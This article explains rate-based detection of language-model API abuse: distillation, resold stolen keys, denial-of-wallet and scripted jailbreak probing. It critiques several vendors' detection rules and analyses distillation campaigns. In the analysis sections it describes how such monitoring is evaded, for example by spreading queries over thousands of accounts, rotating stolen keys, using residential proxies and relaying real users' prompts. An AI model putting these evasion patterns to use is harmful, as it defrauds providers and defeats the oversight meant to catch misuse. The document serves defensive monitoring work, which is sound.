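# Detecting abuse of language-model APIs by request rate: time windows, request counts and prompt diversity

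## What a rate-based rule counts and which abuses it looks for

Rate-based abuse detection means counting the requests that each customer of a language-model service sends, often along with some measure of how much the prompts differ, and investigating customers whose counts stand out. Companies that sell access to models do this to find people who are copying or misusing the models. Companies that buy access do it to find out whether someone else is spending their money. Counting takes little compute and doesn't require anyone to read the prompts, but a busy honest customer can have the same count as a dishonest one.

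### Requests, accounts and logs

Much commercial use of language models goes through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to a model. Each call, or request, contains a prompt, which is the text the model is to work on, and the service returns a response. Models process text in tokens, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Customers usually pay by the token, so the number of requests is only a loose guide to cost. Some models also generate reasoning tokens before they answer. OpenAI bills these as output even though they never appear in the reply, so a short reply can be expensive.

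Each request carries a credential, typically an API key, which is a secret string that identifies the customer's account. Anyone who has the key can make requests that are billed to that account. One account may hold several keys.

A connector is a software integration that sends requests from many people or programs under one credential, so thousands of users may look like one customer to the provider. The web-hosting company Vercel runs a gateway of this kind. Its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes the usual remedy, which is to send a code with each request that distinguishes the end user without revealing who they are. If an organisation using OpenAI's cybersecurity models does not supply a code for each user, OpenAI may suspend the entire organisation once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds.

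A rate-based rule can count only what the logs record. For Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies, AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* lists what a log entry holds: the time, the account, the caller's identity, the model, the prompt and response, and the token counts for each. In a sample entry from AWS's *How do I check the number of tokens*, the prompt "Good morning." has 3 input tokens, the reply has 29 tokens, and the latency is 454 milliseconds. Amazon fills in every field except an optional set of tags, which the caller writes. AWS provides a query that uses such a tag to split the totals by user. This is useful for bookkeeping, but the tag is weak evidence of who sent a request, because a thief with a working key can write anything there or leave it blank.

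Amazon leaves this logging off by default, and the logs cover only calls made through one of the service's endpoints. A company that discovers a stolen key may therefore have no record of its normal traffic from before the theft.

### Four abuses that leave a trace in volume

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes abuse when the provider's terms forbid it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls this adversarial distillation, and includes taking a model's hidden reasoning as well as its answers.

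A training set needs many examples, so collecting one probably requires a large volume of requests over days or weeks (Anthropic attributes more than 16 million exchanges to three companies). Nearly all the prompts should differ in wording but resemble each other in structure and subject. Anthropic's list of hallmarks includes "highly repetitive structures" and volume concentrated in a few areas. The same traffic would therefore score high on diversity under a rule that counts different texts and low under one that compares meanings.

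Some signs of distillation do not depend on the prompts. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It recommends watching the ratio of usage to subscription, new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and throughput on the scale of a large enterprise. CyberInsider, reporting on the advisory, adds automated activity around the clock.

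According to the security firm Truesec, criminals break into organisations, steal their model credentials and resell the access, leaving the victim with the bill. Truesec says the cost can pass $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a model Anthropic has long since superseded. This abuse should show up differently, as a jump in requests relative to the account's own history, though the new rate may still be modest by the provider's standards. Prompts should become more varied if many unrelated buyers share the key, but less varied if a single thief uses it for one big job.

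Signs other than request volume can also point to a stolen key. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services*, which lists the warnings that Defender for Cloud can raise, includes an alert for changes in client software, IP range or authentication method. Microsoft cautions that valid requests can also trigger it.

In a wallet attack, the attacker sends requests to run up the victim's bill. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls this "denial of wallet" in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. The crude version is to repeat one request over and over, which produces very high volume with almost no variety. Microsoft has one alert for this pattern and another for volume that does not fit the resource's past usage.

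An attacker who chooses prompts carefully needs fewer requests. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP moved this risk from tenth place to sixth in its new edition because a cheap prompt can now set off very expensive computation, and that OWASP no longer considers limiting the number of requests enough. Accidents can also look like abuse. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one user request can become "dozens or hundreds of operations" when it is handled by an agent, a program in which a model works through a task in steps. An agent stuck in a loop can drain a budget as thoroughly as an attacker, so whoever pays the bill will want an alert in either case.

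The fourth abuse is automated probing and misuse. A prober runs a script that tries prompts until one gets past the model's safeguards. This should produce a burst of near-copies, each a few words different from the last, but the burst may total only a few hundred requests, fewer than a busy office sends in a morning, so volume is weak evidence of probing. Microsoft describes its own reconnaissance alert by what the prompts try to extract and doesn't mention how many there are. Bulk misuse, such as generating spam from a template, should produce more requests and similarly repetitive text.

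Unusually low and unusually high prompt diversity can both be suspicious. Low diversity fits a wallet attack, high diversity fits a resold key, and distillation can show either, depending on how one measures diversity.

### Rate limits and detection rules

Providers also cap request rates. Like a detection rule, a rate limit compares a count with a threshold. The limit refuses or delays whatever exceeds the threshold, whoever sends it, while a detection rule marks traffic as suspicious and somebody then decides what to do about it. OpenAI states its limits in units such as requests or tokens per minute or per day, and applies them to organisations and projects rather than to individual users. A program that exceeds a limit gets error code 429 and has to wait. OpenAI gives protection against abuse as one reason for the limits, alongside fair access for other customers and the load on its servers.

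The numbers can be far apart. In Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, is 4,000 requests a minute, or 5.76 million a day. An account could send 2,000 requests at a steady pace in thirty seconds without being refused. The spending cap would stop the account sooner than the request limit would, since organisations on Anthropic's Start tier can spend at most $500 a month.

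Limits also tend to apply over short periods. Anthropic replenishes an organisation's allowance continuously and may enforce 60 requests a minute as one a second, so the limit mostly affects customers who send requests in bursts. Someone who sends three requests a second, day and night, makes about 259,000 a day but stays far below a limit of 4,000 a minute, so that limit would not stop them from collecting training data.

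The same threshold can serve as a rate limit or a detection rule. OpenAI advises developers whose products give other people access to a model to set a usage limit for each user per day, week or month, and to consider "a hard cap or a manual review process" for those who exceed it. The threshold is a rate limit if exceeding it triggers the cap, and a detection rule if exceeding it triggers the review.

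### The six parts of a rule

A hypothetical rule might raise an alert when an account sends more than 2,000 requests and more than 1,500 distinct prompts in 24 hours. That description includes four of the six parts a rule needs for a computer to run it and for somebody to act on it.

| Part | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting unit | Whose requests to add together | One account |
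| Filter | Which requests to include | Missing; for instance, leave out refused requests and automatic retries |
| Window | The period over which to count | 24 hours |
| Quantity counted | What to add up | Requests, and prompts with different text |
| Threshold | The value that raises an alert | Above 2,000 and above 1,500, both at once |
| Action | What happens after the alert | Missing; for instance, an analyst reviews the account |

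The missing filter can inflate the count. OpenAI's official software libraries retry certain failed requests automatically, so one action by a user can send the same prompt several times. Batches can cause an undercount. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch, and a rule that counted only the submission would record a single call.

The parts the rule does include are also ambiguous. "24 hours" could mean a calendar day or any 24 consecutive hours. An account that sends 1,900 requests shortly before midnight and 1,900 shortly after exceeds 2,000 only if the rule means any 24 consecutive hours. Software that writes the current time into every prompt makes every prompt distinct, even if the rest of the text is the same.

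Engineers already run queries that contain some parts of a detection rule. One query in AWS's *Creating Custom Dashboards for GenAI Telemetry* is meant to find waste. It counts requests with more than 2,000 input tokens and fewer than 200 output tokens so that an engineer can trace them to the service responsible. Adding a threshold on the count and an action to take when it is crossed would make the query a detection rule.

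*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that examines a batch of requests, which may come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole API over a short interval. It measures how far the batch is from normal traffic, rather than counting requests as a rate-based rule does.

When its safety systems suspect a violation, OpenAI may delay a response while it runs more checks, send a warning email, block one end user or revoke the whole organisation's access. Those systems look at content, but a provider could use any of these steps with a rate-based rule.

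An account that collects training data with 5,000 differently worded prompts a day meets both conditions of the invented rule, and so does a stolen key with thirty buyers who send 100 different prompts each. The rule misses a wallet attack that repeats one prompt 50,000 times, which meets only the first condition, and a prober who needs 400 attempts, who meets neither. It also raises a false alert every day for a company that uses the API to sort 3,000 customer emails a day.

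If the person collecting training data spreads the 5,000 prompts evenly over five accounts, the rule no longer triggers an alert. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reports that monitors that checked each account separately caught essentially none of the campaigns spread over many accounts.

The two thresholds also overlap. An account with more than 1,500 distinct prompts must have sent more than 1,500 requests, so the request threshold changes the result only for accounts that send between 1,501 and 2,000. For very busy accounts, the prompt threshold hardly tests variety, because 1,500 distinct prompts are three-quarters of 2,000 requests but less than 4 percent of 40,000.

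### Detection rate, false positive rate and precision

Suppose a provider applies the rule to 10,000 accounts for one day and, unrealistically, knows whether each one is abusive. The counts in this example are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Legitimate accounts | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of abusive accounts that the rule flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that the rule flags, here 199 out of 9,950, or 2 percent. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, here 40 out of 239, or about 17 percent. The same definitions apply when counting windows of traffic instead of accounts.

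Even with a false positive rate of 2 percent, five alerts in six concern an innocent customer, because legitimate accounts far outnumber abusive ones. Readers should check which of the three figures a claim about a detector uses.

A real provider can fill in only part of this table. If analysts review every alert and judge correctly, they can fill in the flagged column and calculate precision. The ten abusive accounts that the rule missed are among 9,761 that nobody has examined, so the provider has to measure the detection rate another way, such as by sending its own test traffic.

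Raising the thresholds can only reduce the number of accounts flagged, legitimate and abusive alike. The rule then wrongly flags fewer legitimate customers but may miss more abusive ones, and the traffic determines how many of each. The example uses round numbers (2,000 requests, 1,500 prompts and 24 hours) without justifying them, so it doesn't show how to choose the numbers for such a rule.

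## Published detection rules and the numbers in them

Several security companies publish detection rules for language-model traffic. Most of the rules run on the logs of a customer's cloud account, so they protect the company that pays for a model rather than the provider that sells it. Some security companies publish the query itself, which lets anyone check what the thresholds do, while others publish only a description.

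### Elastic's rule for heavy use of Bedrock

Elastic, which sells software for searching and monitoring logs, has published the query for a rule covering Amazon's Bedrock service, *Potential Abuse of Resources by High Token Count and Large Response Sizes* (2024). The rule runs every 10 minutes, searches the past 60 minutes of log entries, groups them by user, and raises an alert for any user who meets four conditions at once.

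| Quantity, for one user | Value required |
|---|---|
| Tokens in the longest prompt | More than 5,000 |
| Requests | More than 10 |
| Average tokens per response | More than 500 |
| Score calculated from the other three | More than 10 |

Because the windows overlap, a single burst of activity can meet the conditions in about six runs in a row.

Elastic describes the rule's targets as users who "consistently generate high input token counts", but the query checks only each user's longest prompt, so one long prompt among fifty short ones is enough to match.

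The rule also requires all its conditions to hold at once, so it misses abuse that uses only short prompts. Someone who collects training data with 10,000 short prompts an hour never meets the prompt-length condition, however long the answers are, and neither does a wallet attack that repeats a short prompt. Once a user has sent eleven requests, further requests don't affect whether the rule raises an alert, so it mostly tests how big the requests are rather than how many there are.

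### The score that filters out nobody

The query calculates the score like this:

score = (longest prompt ÷ 1,000) × requests × (average response ÷ 500)

A user who only just meets the other three conditions scores more than 5 × 11 × 1 = 55. The longest prompt is over 5,000 tokens, so the first factor is more than 5. The second factor, the number of requests, is at least 11. The average response is over 500 tokens, so the last factor is more than 1.

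Every user who reaches the last filter in Elastic's rule already has a score above 55, so requiring a score above 10 removes nobody. Raising the required score would have no effect until it passed 55.

The score still ranks the flagged users, which gives an analyst somewhere to start, but it multiplies the longest prompt by the number of requests, as if every prompt were that long. Suppose two users each send 20 requests and get responses averaging 600 tokens. One sends a single prompt of 50,000 tokens and 19 of 100 tokens, totaling 51,900 tokens, and scores 1,200. The other sends 20 prompts of 10,000 tokens each, totaling 200,000 tokens, and scores 240. The second user sent almost four times as much text but ranks far lower. Using the total number of input tokens instead would have avoided this.

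### How a coding assistant sets it off

A programmer working with a coding assistant can meet all of Elastic's conditions within an hour. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded their own daily use of two such assistants, Claude Code and Codex, across 43 developers and 4,265 sessions. These assistants work in a loop, calling the model, running a tool such as a file search, adding the result to the prompt and calling the model again.

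The request condition is easy to meet. The average task took 8.8 model calls and 4.3 minutes, so two such tasks would pass ten calls in under nine minutes. Some very long tasks raise the averages, but at least half of the sessions included 15 or more calls that followed a tool result.

So is the prompt condition. The median call reused about 119,000 tokens of earlier conversation, which the provider keeps in a cache so that the model doesn't have to process it again. Not every log counts cached text as part of the prompt. Without the reused text, the calls to Claude still took in about 8,500 tokens each on average, going by the totals that Zhu and colleagues report. (A log that also left out text on its way into the cache would show less.)

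The response condition is the one a programmer might fail. The same totals give an average of about 690 output tokens per call for Claude and 416 for Codex, while the median across both was 214. Most responses are short and a few are long, so one or two long ones can determine whether a programmer meets the condition.

In an invented example, a programmer asks the assistant to reorganise two long files. The assistant makes 12 calls in fifteen minutes, and the largest prompt has 30,000 tokens. Ten responses are instructions to tools, at 200 tokens each, and the other two are rewritten files, at 2,500 tokens each. The average response is 583 tokens and the score is 420, so the programmer triggers an alert.

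These developers were mostly studying the systems that run language models, and they may use assistants more heavily than most people. But the 5,000-token threshold looks low for ordinary traffic too. *State of AI* (2026) examined requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. It found that the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to more than 6,000, and that programming prompts often exceed 20,000. The average response grew from about 150 tokens to 400.

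When Elastic created its rule in May 2024, 5,000 tokens was roughly three times the length of the average prompt on OpenRouter. It is now below the average. Version 7 of the rule still used the same four numbers as version 2. Bedrock customers may differ from OpenRouter's, but prompts of 5,000 tokens, once unusual, are probably now routine for many of them.

### Rules that count requests

Elastic's more recent rule, *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* (2026), uses volume alone and raises an alert when one identity makes at least 500 successful calls to one model within 60 minutes. It is meant to detect membership inference, in which an attacker compares many samples against a model to work out whether particular records were in its training data. Content filters don't catch this because the prompts look harmless.

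This rule uses CloudTrail, Amazon's record of actions in an account, which includes these calls by default. It therefore works for customers who never turned on Bedrock's own logging of prompts and responses. But CloudTrail doesn't contain the prompts, so the rule can't distinguish 500 variations on one question from 500 unrelated questions.

Five hundred calls an hour is one every 7.2 seconds. At the average pace in the TraceLab data, a coding assistant that never paused would make about 120 calls an hour, so a programmer running one assistant would stay well below the threshold. Five assistants running at once under the same identity would exceed it.

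In its investigation guide, Elastic describes the rule as "tuned to the loud case" and tells analysts to treat an alert as supporting evidence, not proof. In the notes on false positives, it warns that ordinary agents, chat applications, evaluations and load tests "will exceed any fixed threshold", so customers should adjust the number to their own deployment.

A third rule, Elastic's *Potential Denial of Azure OpenAI ML Service* (2025), covers OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. It divides time into one-minute blocks and flags any block in which a resource receives at least 10 requests with an average length of at least 5,000. A resource is a customer's deployment of the service and may serve a whole company, so 10 requests in a minute is not many. Elastic doesn't give the unit of length. If it is characters, 5,000 is only about 1,250 tokens, at four characters per token.

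Elastic has published request thresholds of more than 10 an hour, 500 an hour and 10 a minute. The rules have different aims and count different things, so the numbers needn't agree, and a threshold copied from one rule into another would mean very little.

Comments in a query can also be misleading. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* looks for calls that skip Bedrock's content filters. The query has a comment about creating one-minute blocks and does calculate them, but it then adds up the calls by user without using the blocks. Its threshold of more than 5 calls therefore applies to the entire period searched, and an engineer who trusted the comment would expect far fewer alerts.

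Some rules for detecting stolen keys have no volume threshold. Datadog's *Amazon Bedrock activity InvokeModel multiple regions* triggers when a long-term key calls models in several of Amazon's regions. Another rule, reproduced on detection.fyi as *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key*, triggers when someone lists the available models and then calls one. Analysts check for a burst of calls only after the alert, as further evidence of theft. Honest customers are less likely to set off rules like these through heavy use alone.

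### Splunk's moving thresholds

Splunk, which also sells log-analysis software, publishes a rule called *AWS Bedrock Claude excessive use of tokens* that calculates its threshold from the traffic. The rule computes the mean and standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around their mean) of each identity's response lengths. It flags the identity if its longest response is more than two standard deviations above the mean.

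Splunk's search runs once an hour and covers only the 60 minutes from 70 to 10 minutes before each run. What Splunk calls the identity's "own historical baseline" therefore contains no earlier history, and it includes the suspicious response that is being compared with it.

This has odd effects when there are few requests. The largest of *n* values can be at most (*n* − 1)/√*n* standard deviations above the mean. For five values that limit is 1.79, so an identity with five or fewer responses can never trigger an alert, even if one response is enormous. For six values it is 2.04, just above the two standard deviations needed for an alert. Five responses of 200 tokens and one of 201 have a mean of 200.17 and a standard deviation of 0.41, which puts the threshold at 200.98, so the response of 201 tokens triggers an alert.

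Busy identities, by contrast, will trigger this rule most of the time. If response lengths followed a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of them would be more than two standard deviations above the mean, and 100 independent responses would have about a 90 percent chance of including at least one that long. Real response lengths don't follow a bell curve, but the conclusion still holds. A thief who requests only very long responses may not trigger the rule, because those responses raise the mean.

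Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Claude Unusually Large Prompts* flags a prompt that is longer than 1,000 tokens and more than one standard deviation above the mean length of all users' prompts in the same hour. If prompt lengths followed a bell curve, about 16 percent would exceed the second threshold, so the rule would flag a sizeable share of ordinary traffic.

Splunk limits the harm these rules can do by leaving both off by default and by having an alert add 20 points to a risk score without opening a case for an analyst. A weak signal can be useful when handled this way, as long as nobody acts on it alone.

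### Alerts without a published query

Microsoft and the security company Palo Alto Networks describe their alerts but do not publish the logic behind them. Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's monitoring product, has the two wallet-attack alerts already mentioned, one for many identical requests and one for unusual volume. Microsoft says both count the traffic to an AI resource and rates both as medium severity, but it doesn't give a time window or threshold for either.

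Microsoft also does not define "identical". The alert might require requests to match character for character, or it might ignore a changing date or user name. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes the trigger more loosely as "repeated, or high-frequency, or patterned requests".

The volume alert compares a resource with its own past, so it must need some history. Microsoft doesn't say how much, so a customer who has just started using a model can't tell from the documentation when protection begins. A separate alert, for unusual exposure of sensitive data, doesn't fire for new resources "for a certain period of time", and the volume alert may well work the same way.

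*Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services*, an alert in Palo Alto Networks' Cortex product, covers sudden spikes in requests to a model. It has an activation period of 14 days, a training period of 30 days, a test period of 10 minutes and a deduplication period of 5 days. The alert's page doesn't explain these terms, but they probably mean that the alert starts working after two weeks, learns from up to a month of traffic, checks ten minutes at a time and doesn't repeat for five days.

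The page doesn't specify how large a spike has to be. It gives the medium-severity version of the alert the same description as the usual low-severity one, so a reader can't tell what makes a spike more serious.

| Rule or alert | Window | Threshold | Past traffic used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic, heavy use of Bedrock | 60 minutes | Over 10 requests, 5,000 prompt tokens and 500 response tokens | None |
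| Elastic, calls to a single model | 60 minutes | 500 calls | None |
| Elastic, Azure OpenAI | 1 minute | 10 requests, average length 5,000 | None |
| Splunk, long responses | 60 minutes | Mean plus 2 standard deviations | Only the same 60 minutes |
| Splunk, long prompts | 60 minutes | Mean plus 1 standard deviation, and over 1,000 tokens | Only the same 60 minutes |
| Microsoft, identical requests | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
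| Microsoft, unusual volume | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes, length not disclosed |
| Palo Alto Networks, sudden spike | 10 minutes | Not disclosed | 30 days |

Keeping a threshold secret keeps attackers from aiming just below it, but it also means customers can't work out in advance which of their own programs will trigger the alert, or check the arithmetic as they can with Elastic's score.

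### Where the numbers come from

None of this documentation includes data to support a threshold. For its heavy-use rule, Elastic cites *Elastic Advances LLM Security with Standardized Fields and Integrations*, an Elastic Security Labs article that includes a similar query. That query searches a whole day and uses a threshold of 8,000 for each of prompt tokens, response tokens and request size. The article describes this as "a simple threshold based on our existing experience". It contains no traffic data and no explanation of why the rule uses 5,000 and 500 instead.

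The 500-call threshold is slightly better supported. Elastic says membership inference takes "hundreds to thousands" of similar queries, and 500 falls within that range, so some attacks would probably reach the threshold. But the range doesn't show how many honest customers would reach it too, and Elastic's own warning suggests that many would.

Splunk's two token rules pass automated tests on a sample dataset, which is good evidence that the searches run, but Splunk doesn't report what share of normal identities they flag. Soto says in *Using Splunk to Monitor AWS Bedrock Claude Security* that the company built its detections on real production logs, and calls them "a starting point". Soto also warns that service accounts and automated pipelines send requests around the clock and can make the detections very noisy. Neither token rule separates those accounts from human users.

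Sumo Logic, another log-analysis company, treats its numbers as examples and tells readers to find out first what is normal in their own environment. One of its queries looks for prompts longer than 1,000 characters (about 250 tokens), where the 1,000 is a placeholder for the figure readers find. Another adds up each account's input tokens in four-hour blocks.

All the visible thresholds are best treated as starting values, which the customer then replaces with ones derived from a baseline. Palo Alto Networks at least gives specific periods, 14 and 30 days, but it doesn't explain why it chose them either.

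Elastic now labels its heavy-use rule "Noise: Low" but again gives no figure to support it. The label may be accurate for a company whose staff ask a chatbot short questions, but at a company where two hundred programmers use coding assistants through Bedrock, the rule could flag dozens of them in a morning.

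## Whose requests to add together: keys, accounts, connectors and linked accounts

The published rules differ in whose requests they add together. Elastic's Bedrock rules count requests by user, while its Azure rule counts them by deployment. This choice matters as much as the threshold, because 10,000 requests a day could come from one person's script or from a thousand employees.

### Keys and accounts

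A key is usually the smallest unit a provider can count without the customer's help. If a company creates one key for each program, each key's count covers one program, and many programs send requests in a regular pattern. A key that sends 400 requests every night for a month and then 9,000 in one afternoon stands out, even if the company as a whole often sends 9,000 in an afternoon. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article about a customer accused of distillation, recommends separate keys for production, tests and benchmarks. The company can then see where traffic comes from and shut off one suspicious key without stopping everything else.

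Counting only by key gives a customer with ten keys ten separate counts and no total. Counting by account gives the total but can hide a change in one key's use. Suppose an account normally sends between 37,000 and 43,000 requests a day, and a thief uses one of its keys to send 2,000 more. The account's total will probably stay within its usual range. But if that key normally sends 500 requests a day, its own count has risen fivefold, to 2,500. Providers and customers should count both ways if they have the resources.

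Stolen keys also make alerts harder to interpret, because the records attribute the thief's activity to the key's owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, lists this "cover" among the benefits of a stolen key. One hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, with software that rotated among them, so the hacktivist's requests blended in with those of the legitimate owners. Criminals Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group used another stolen key for about three weeks.

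Campaigns that last for weeks suggest that nobody was comparing each key's traffic with its own history, or that the extra traffic was too small to notice. Anthropic says the keys that reach fraudulent resellers most often come from customers who accidentally exposed them, for instance in public code, mobile apps or chatbots. An alert on such an account correctly identifies unusual traffic, but the account holder is the victim.

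### Connectors and their users

A connector's total is high even when everyone who uses it is behaving normally. Imagine one that serves 5,000 people who each send 20 requests a day, plus one abuser who sends 3,000. The total is 103,000, and the abuser accounts for about 3 percent of it. A threshold of 2,000 would flag the connector every day, with or without the abuser, and a threshold of 150,000 would never flag it. If the provider could count each person's requests separately, it would see that the abuser sends 150 times as many as anyone else.

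To make that possible, the connector has to send an identifier for each user. Requests without one reach the model's provider under a single shared identity, according to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*. Vercel forwards its identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and keeps the same identifier if a request fails at one provider and goes to another.

The identifiers also have gaps. OpenAI recommends them but doesn't require them, and an application has to supply the same value separately to each of OpenAI's APIs. A developer who forgets one API leaves part of a user's traffic without an identifier. Vercel suggests sending a session ID for visitors who haven't signed in, so a visitor who starts a new session also starts a new count. OpenRouter warns against random strings that change between requests, which would make every request seem to come from a new user and keep each user's count at one.

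Like Amazon's tags, the identifiers are only as reliable as whoever writes them. A dishonest connector can invent any number of users. Even an honest one may let a blocked person sign up again under a new name, which OpenAI asks developers to prevent.

Some accounts are undisclosed connectors. Anthropic investigated an account opened with a randomly generated email address and found that it was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. Anthropic was concerned by a grant application for research on dangerous viruses, which one of those customers drafted in about an hour. The account's message total could show heavy use, but not that more than a dozen customers were behind it or which of them deserved attention.

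### Network addresses

A provider can also count requests by network address, which doesn't depend on what the customer chooses to report. But many people can share an address, so a rule that counts by address can add together requests from unrelated people. Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* that a single address of the older IPv4 type may represent hundreds or thousands of people. Internet companies put many subscribers behind one public address (a practice called carrier-grade network address translation), and VPNs and proxies do much the same.

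Counting requests by IP address can just as easily split one organisation's traffic into many modest counts. Anthropic reports that one large pool of fraudulent accounts used residential proxies, which send traffic out through household internet connections and can make one organisation appear at thousands of addresses. Addresses are more useful as a clue that accounts belong together than as a unit for counting requests.

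### Campaigns spread over thousands of accounts

Counting requests by account works best when each abuser has one account. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* describes this as the setting for PRADA and SEAT, two earlier research detectors. In that setting, an honest account contains only honest requests, and an attacker's account contains the complete attack. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* says most deployed defences also examine one account at a time.

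The campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 don't fit that setting. It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Treating an exchange as one request and its response, the average is:

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 667 requests per account

That average is the number of requests per account over an entire campaign. Even an account that sent all 667 in one day would reach only a third of the invented rule's threshold of 2,000 requests a day.

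But we can learn little about any particular account from the average. If all 24,000 accounts sent 667 requests each, the invented rule would catch none. If 23,000 accounts sent 100 requests each and the other 1,000 sent 13,700 each, the total would still be 16 million and the average 667, but the busy accounts would have sent 86 percent of the requests. If they sent them within a few days, the rule could catch all 1,000.

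Anthropic's breakdown shows that exchanges were unevenly spread across the real accounts. Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, which it said used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, Moonshot's accounts averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, about five times the overall average. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, but didn't give the number of accounts for either.

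By September 2026 Anthropic was describing campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest it had measured was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, or about 1.6 million a day. The busiest day had nearly 3 million exchanges, from more than 3,500 accounts. The table covers the cases for which Anthropic gives a number of accounts. Its last column is calculated from the others.

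| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | Over 3 million | 273 | About 1,100 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, one relay | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

None of these averages reaches 2,000 a day. Zhu and colleagues recorded coding assistants making roughly 120 calls an hour. At that pace, an assistant that never paused would make 860 calls in about seven hours. By volume alone, an average Alibaba account on the campaign's busiest day looked like the account of a programmer using a coding assistant for a full workday.

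The Zhipu average is the least certain, because Anthropic says that Zhipu rotated through the 273 accounts but doesn't say that all 3 million exchanges went through them. Even if they all did, the average could be anywhere from about 1,100 requests per account per day, if every account was active for all ten days, to about 11,000, if each was active for only one day before another replaced it. A per-account rule would have had a good chance of catching accounts at the higher rate.

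Moonshot's relay would be much harder to find by counting requests. Anthropic says the company secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers, so the prompts came from real people with real tasks. Each account sent about six a day. The relay carried 30,000 exchanges a day, which was only part of Moonshot's traffic. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to the company between May and July, or about 250,000 a day.

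Only Anthropic has the logs, so outsiders can't recompute these figures, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Its account of how the traffic was divided is still useful for designing a rule. A threshold low enough to flag an account with six requests a day would flag almost every customer.

### Signs that do not depend on a high count

In an advisory published on September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). The agencies recommended sharing intelligence, subtly altering the responses sent to suspected distillers, and monitoring three signs in particular. All three involve comparing an account's usage with what one would expect from that kind of account, so they can work where a fixed count fails.

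The ratio of usage to subscription helps only with customers who pay a flat fee, because the bills of customers who pay by the token rise with their usage. The agencies say the accused companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A provider can look for this by pricing a subscriber's usage at its API rates and dividing by the fee. For example, a hypothetical subscriber who pays $100 a month and uses $150 worth is probably just a keen user, while one who uses $5,000 worth is more likely to be a team or a machine.

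New accounts that go straight to maximum usage are suspicious because most customers need time to write and test their software, while somebody who opens an account to feed an existing collection program doesn't. This sign will produce some false alarms, because a company moving a finished product from another provider doesn't need that time either. The maximum also depends on the provider. Anthropic may start new organisations on limits below its standard ones, partly to prevent fraud, and raises them as the organisation builds up a history, so a small honest customer could reach its starting limit in the first week.

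The third sign is throughput on the scale of a large enterprise, which CyberInsider describes more narrowly as enterprise-scale traffic from consumer subscriptions. The narrower description is more useful because that much traffic is normal for a large enterprise. CyberInsider also lists accounts that people share across several network addresses, but one employee with a phone, an office computer and a VPN would match that description too.

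The advisory's summary gives no numbers for these signs. Elsewhere, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies describe thousands to millions of queries on a single topic as "far exceeding legitimate use". Millions of queries might exceed legitimate use, but a company that sorts 3,000 customer emails a day sends thousands of queries on a single topic within a week. SecureWorld warns that behavioural rules can wrongly flag or wrongly clear large customers and benchmarking projects. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) also says that volume alone can't establish malicious activity, because heavy enterprise workloads produce some of the same signals.

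China rejected the allegations the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry said they had no legal basis. It called distillation a neutral, common technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reported that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance.

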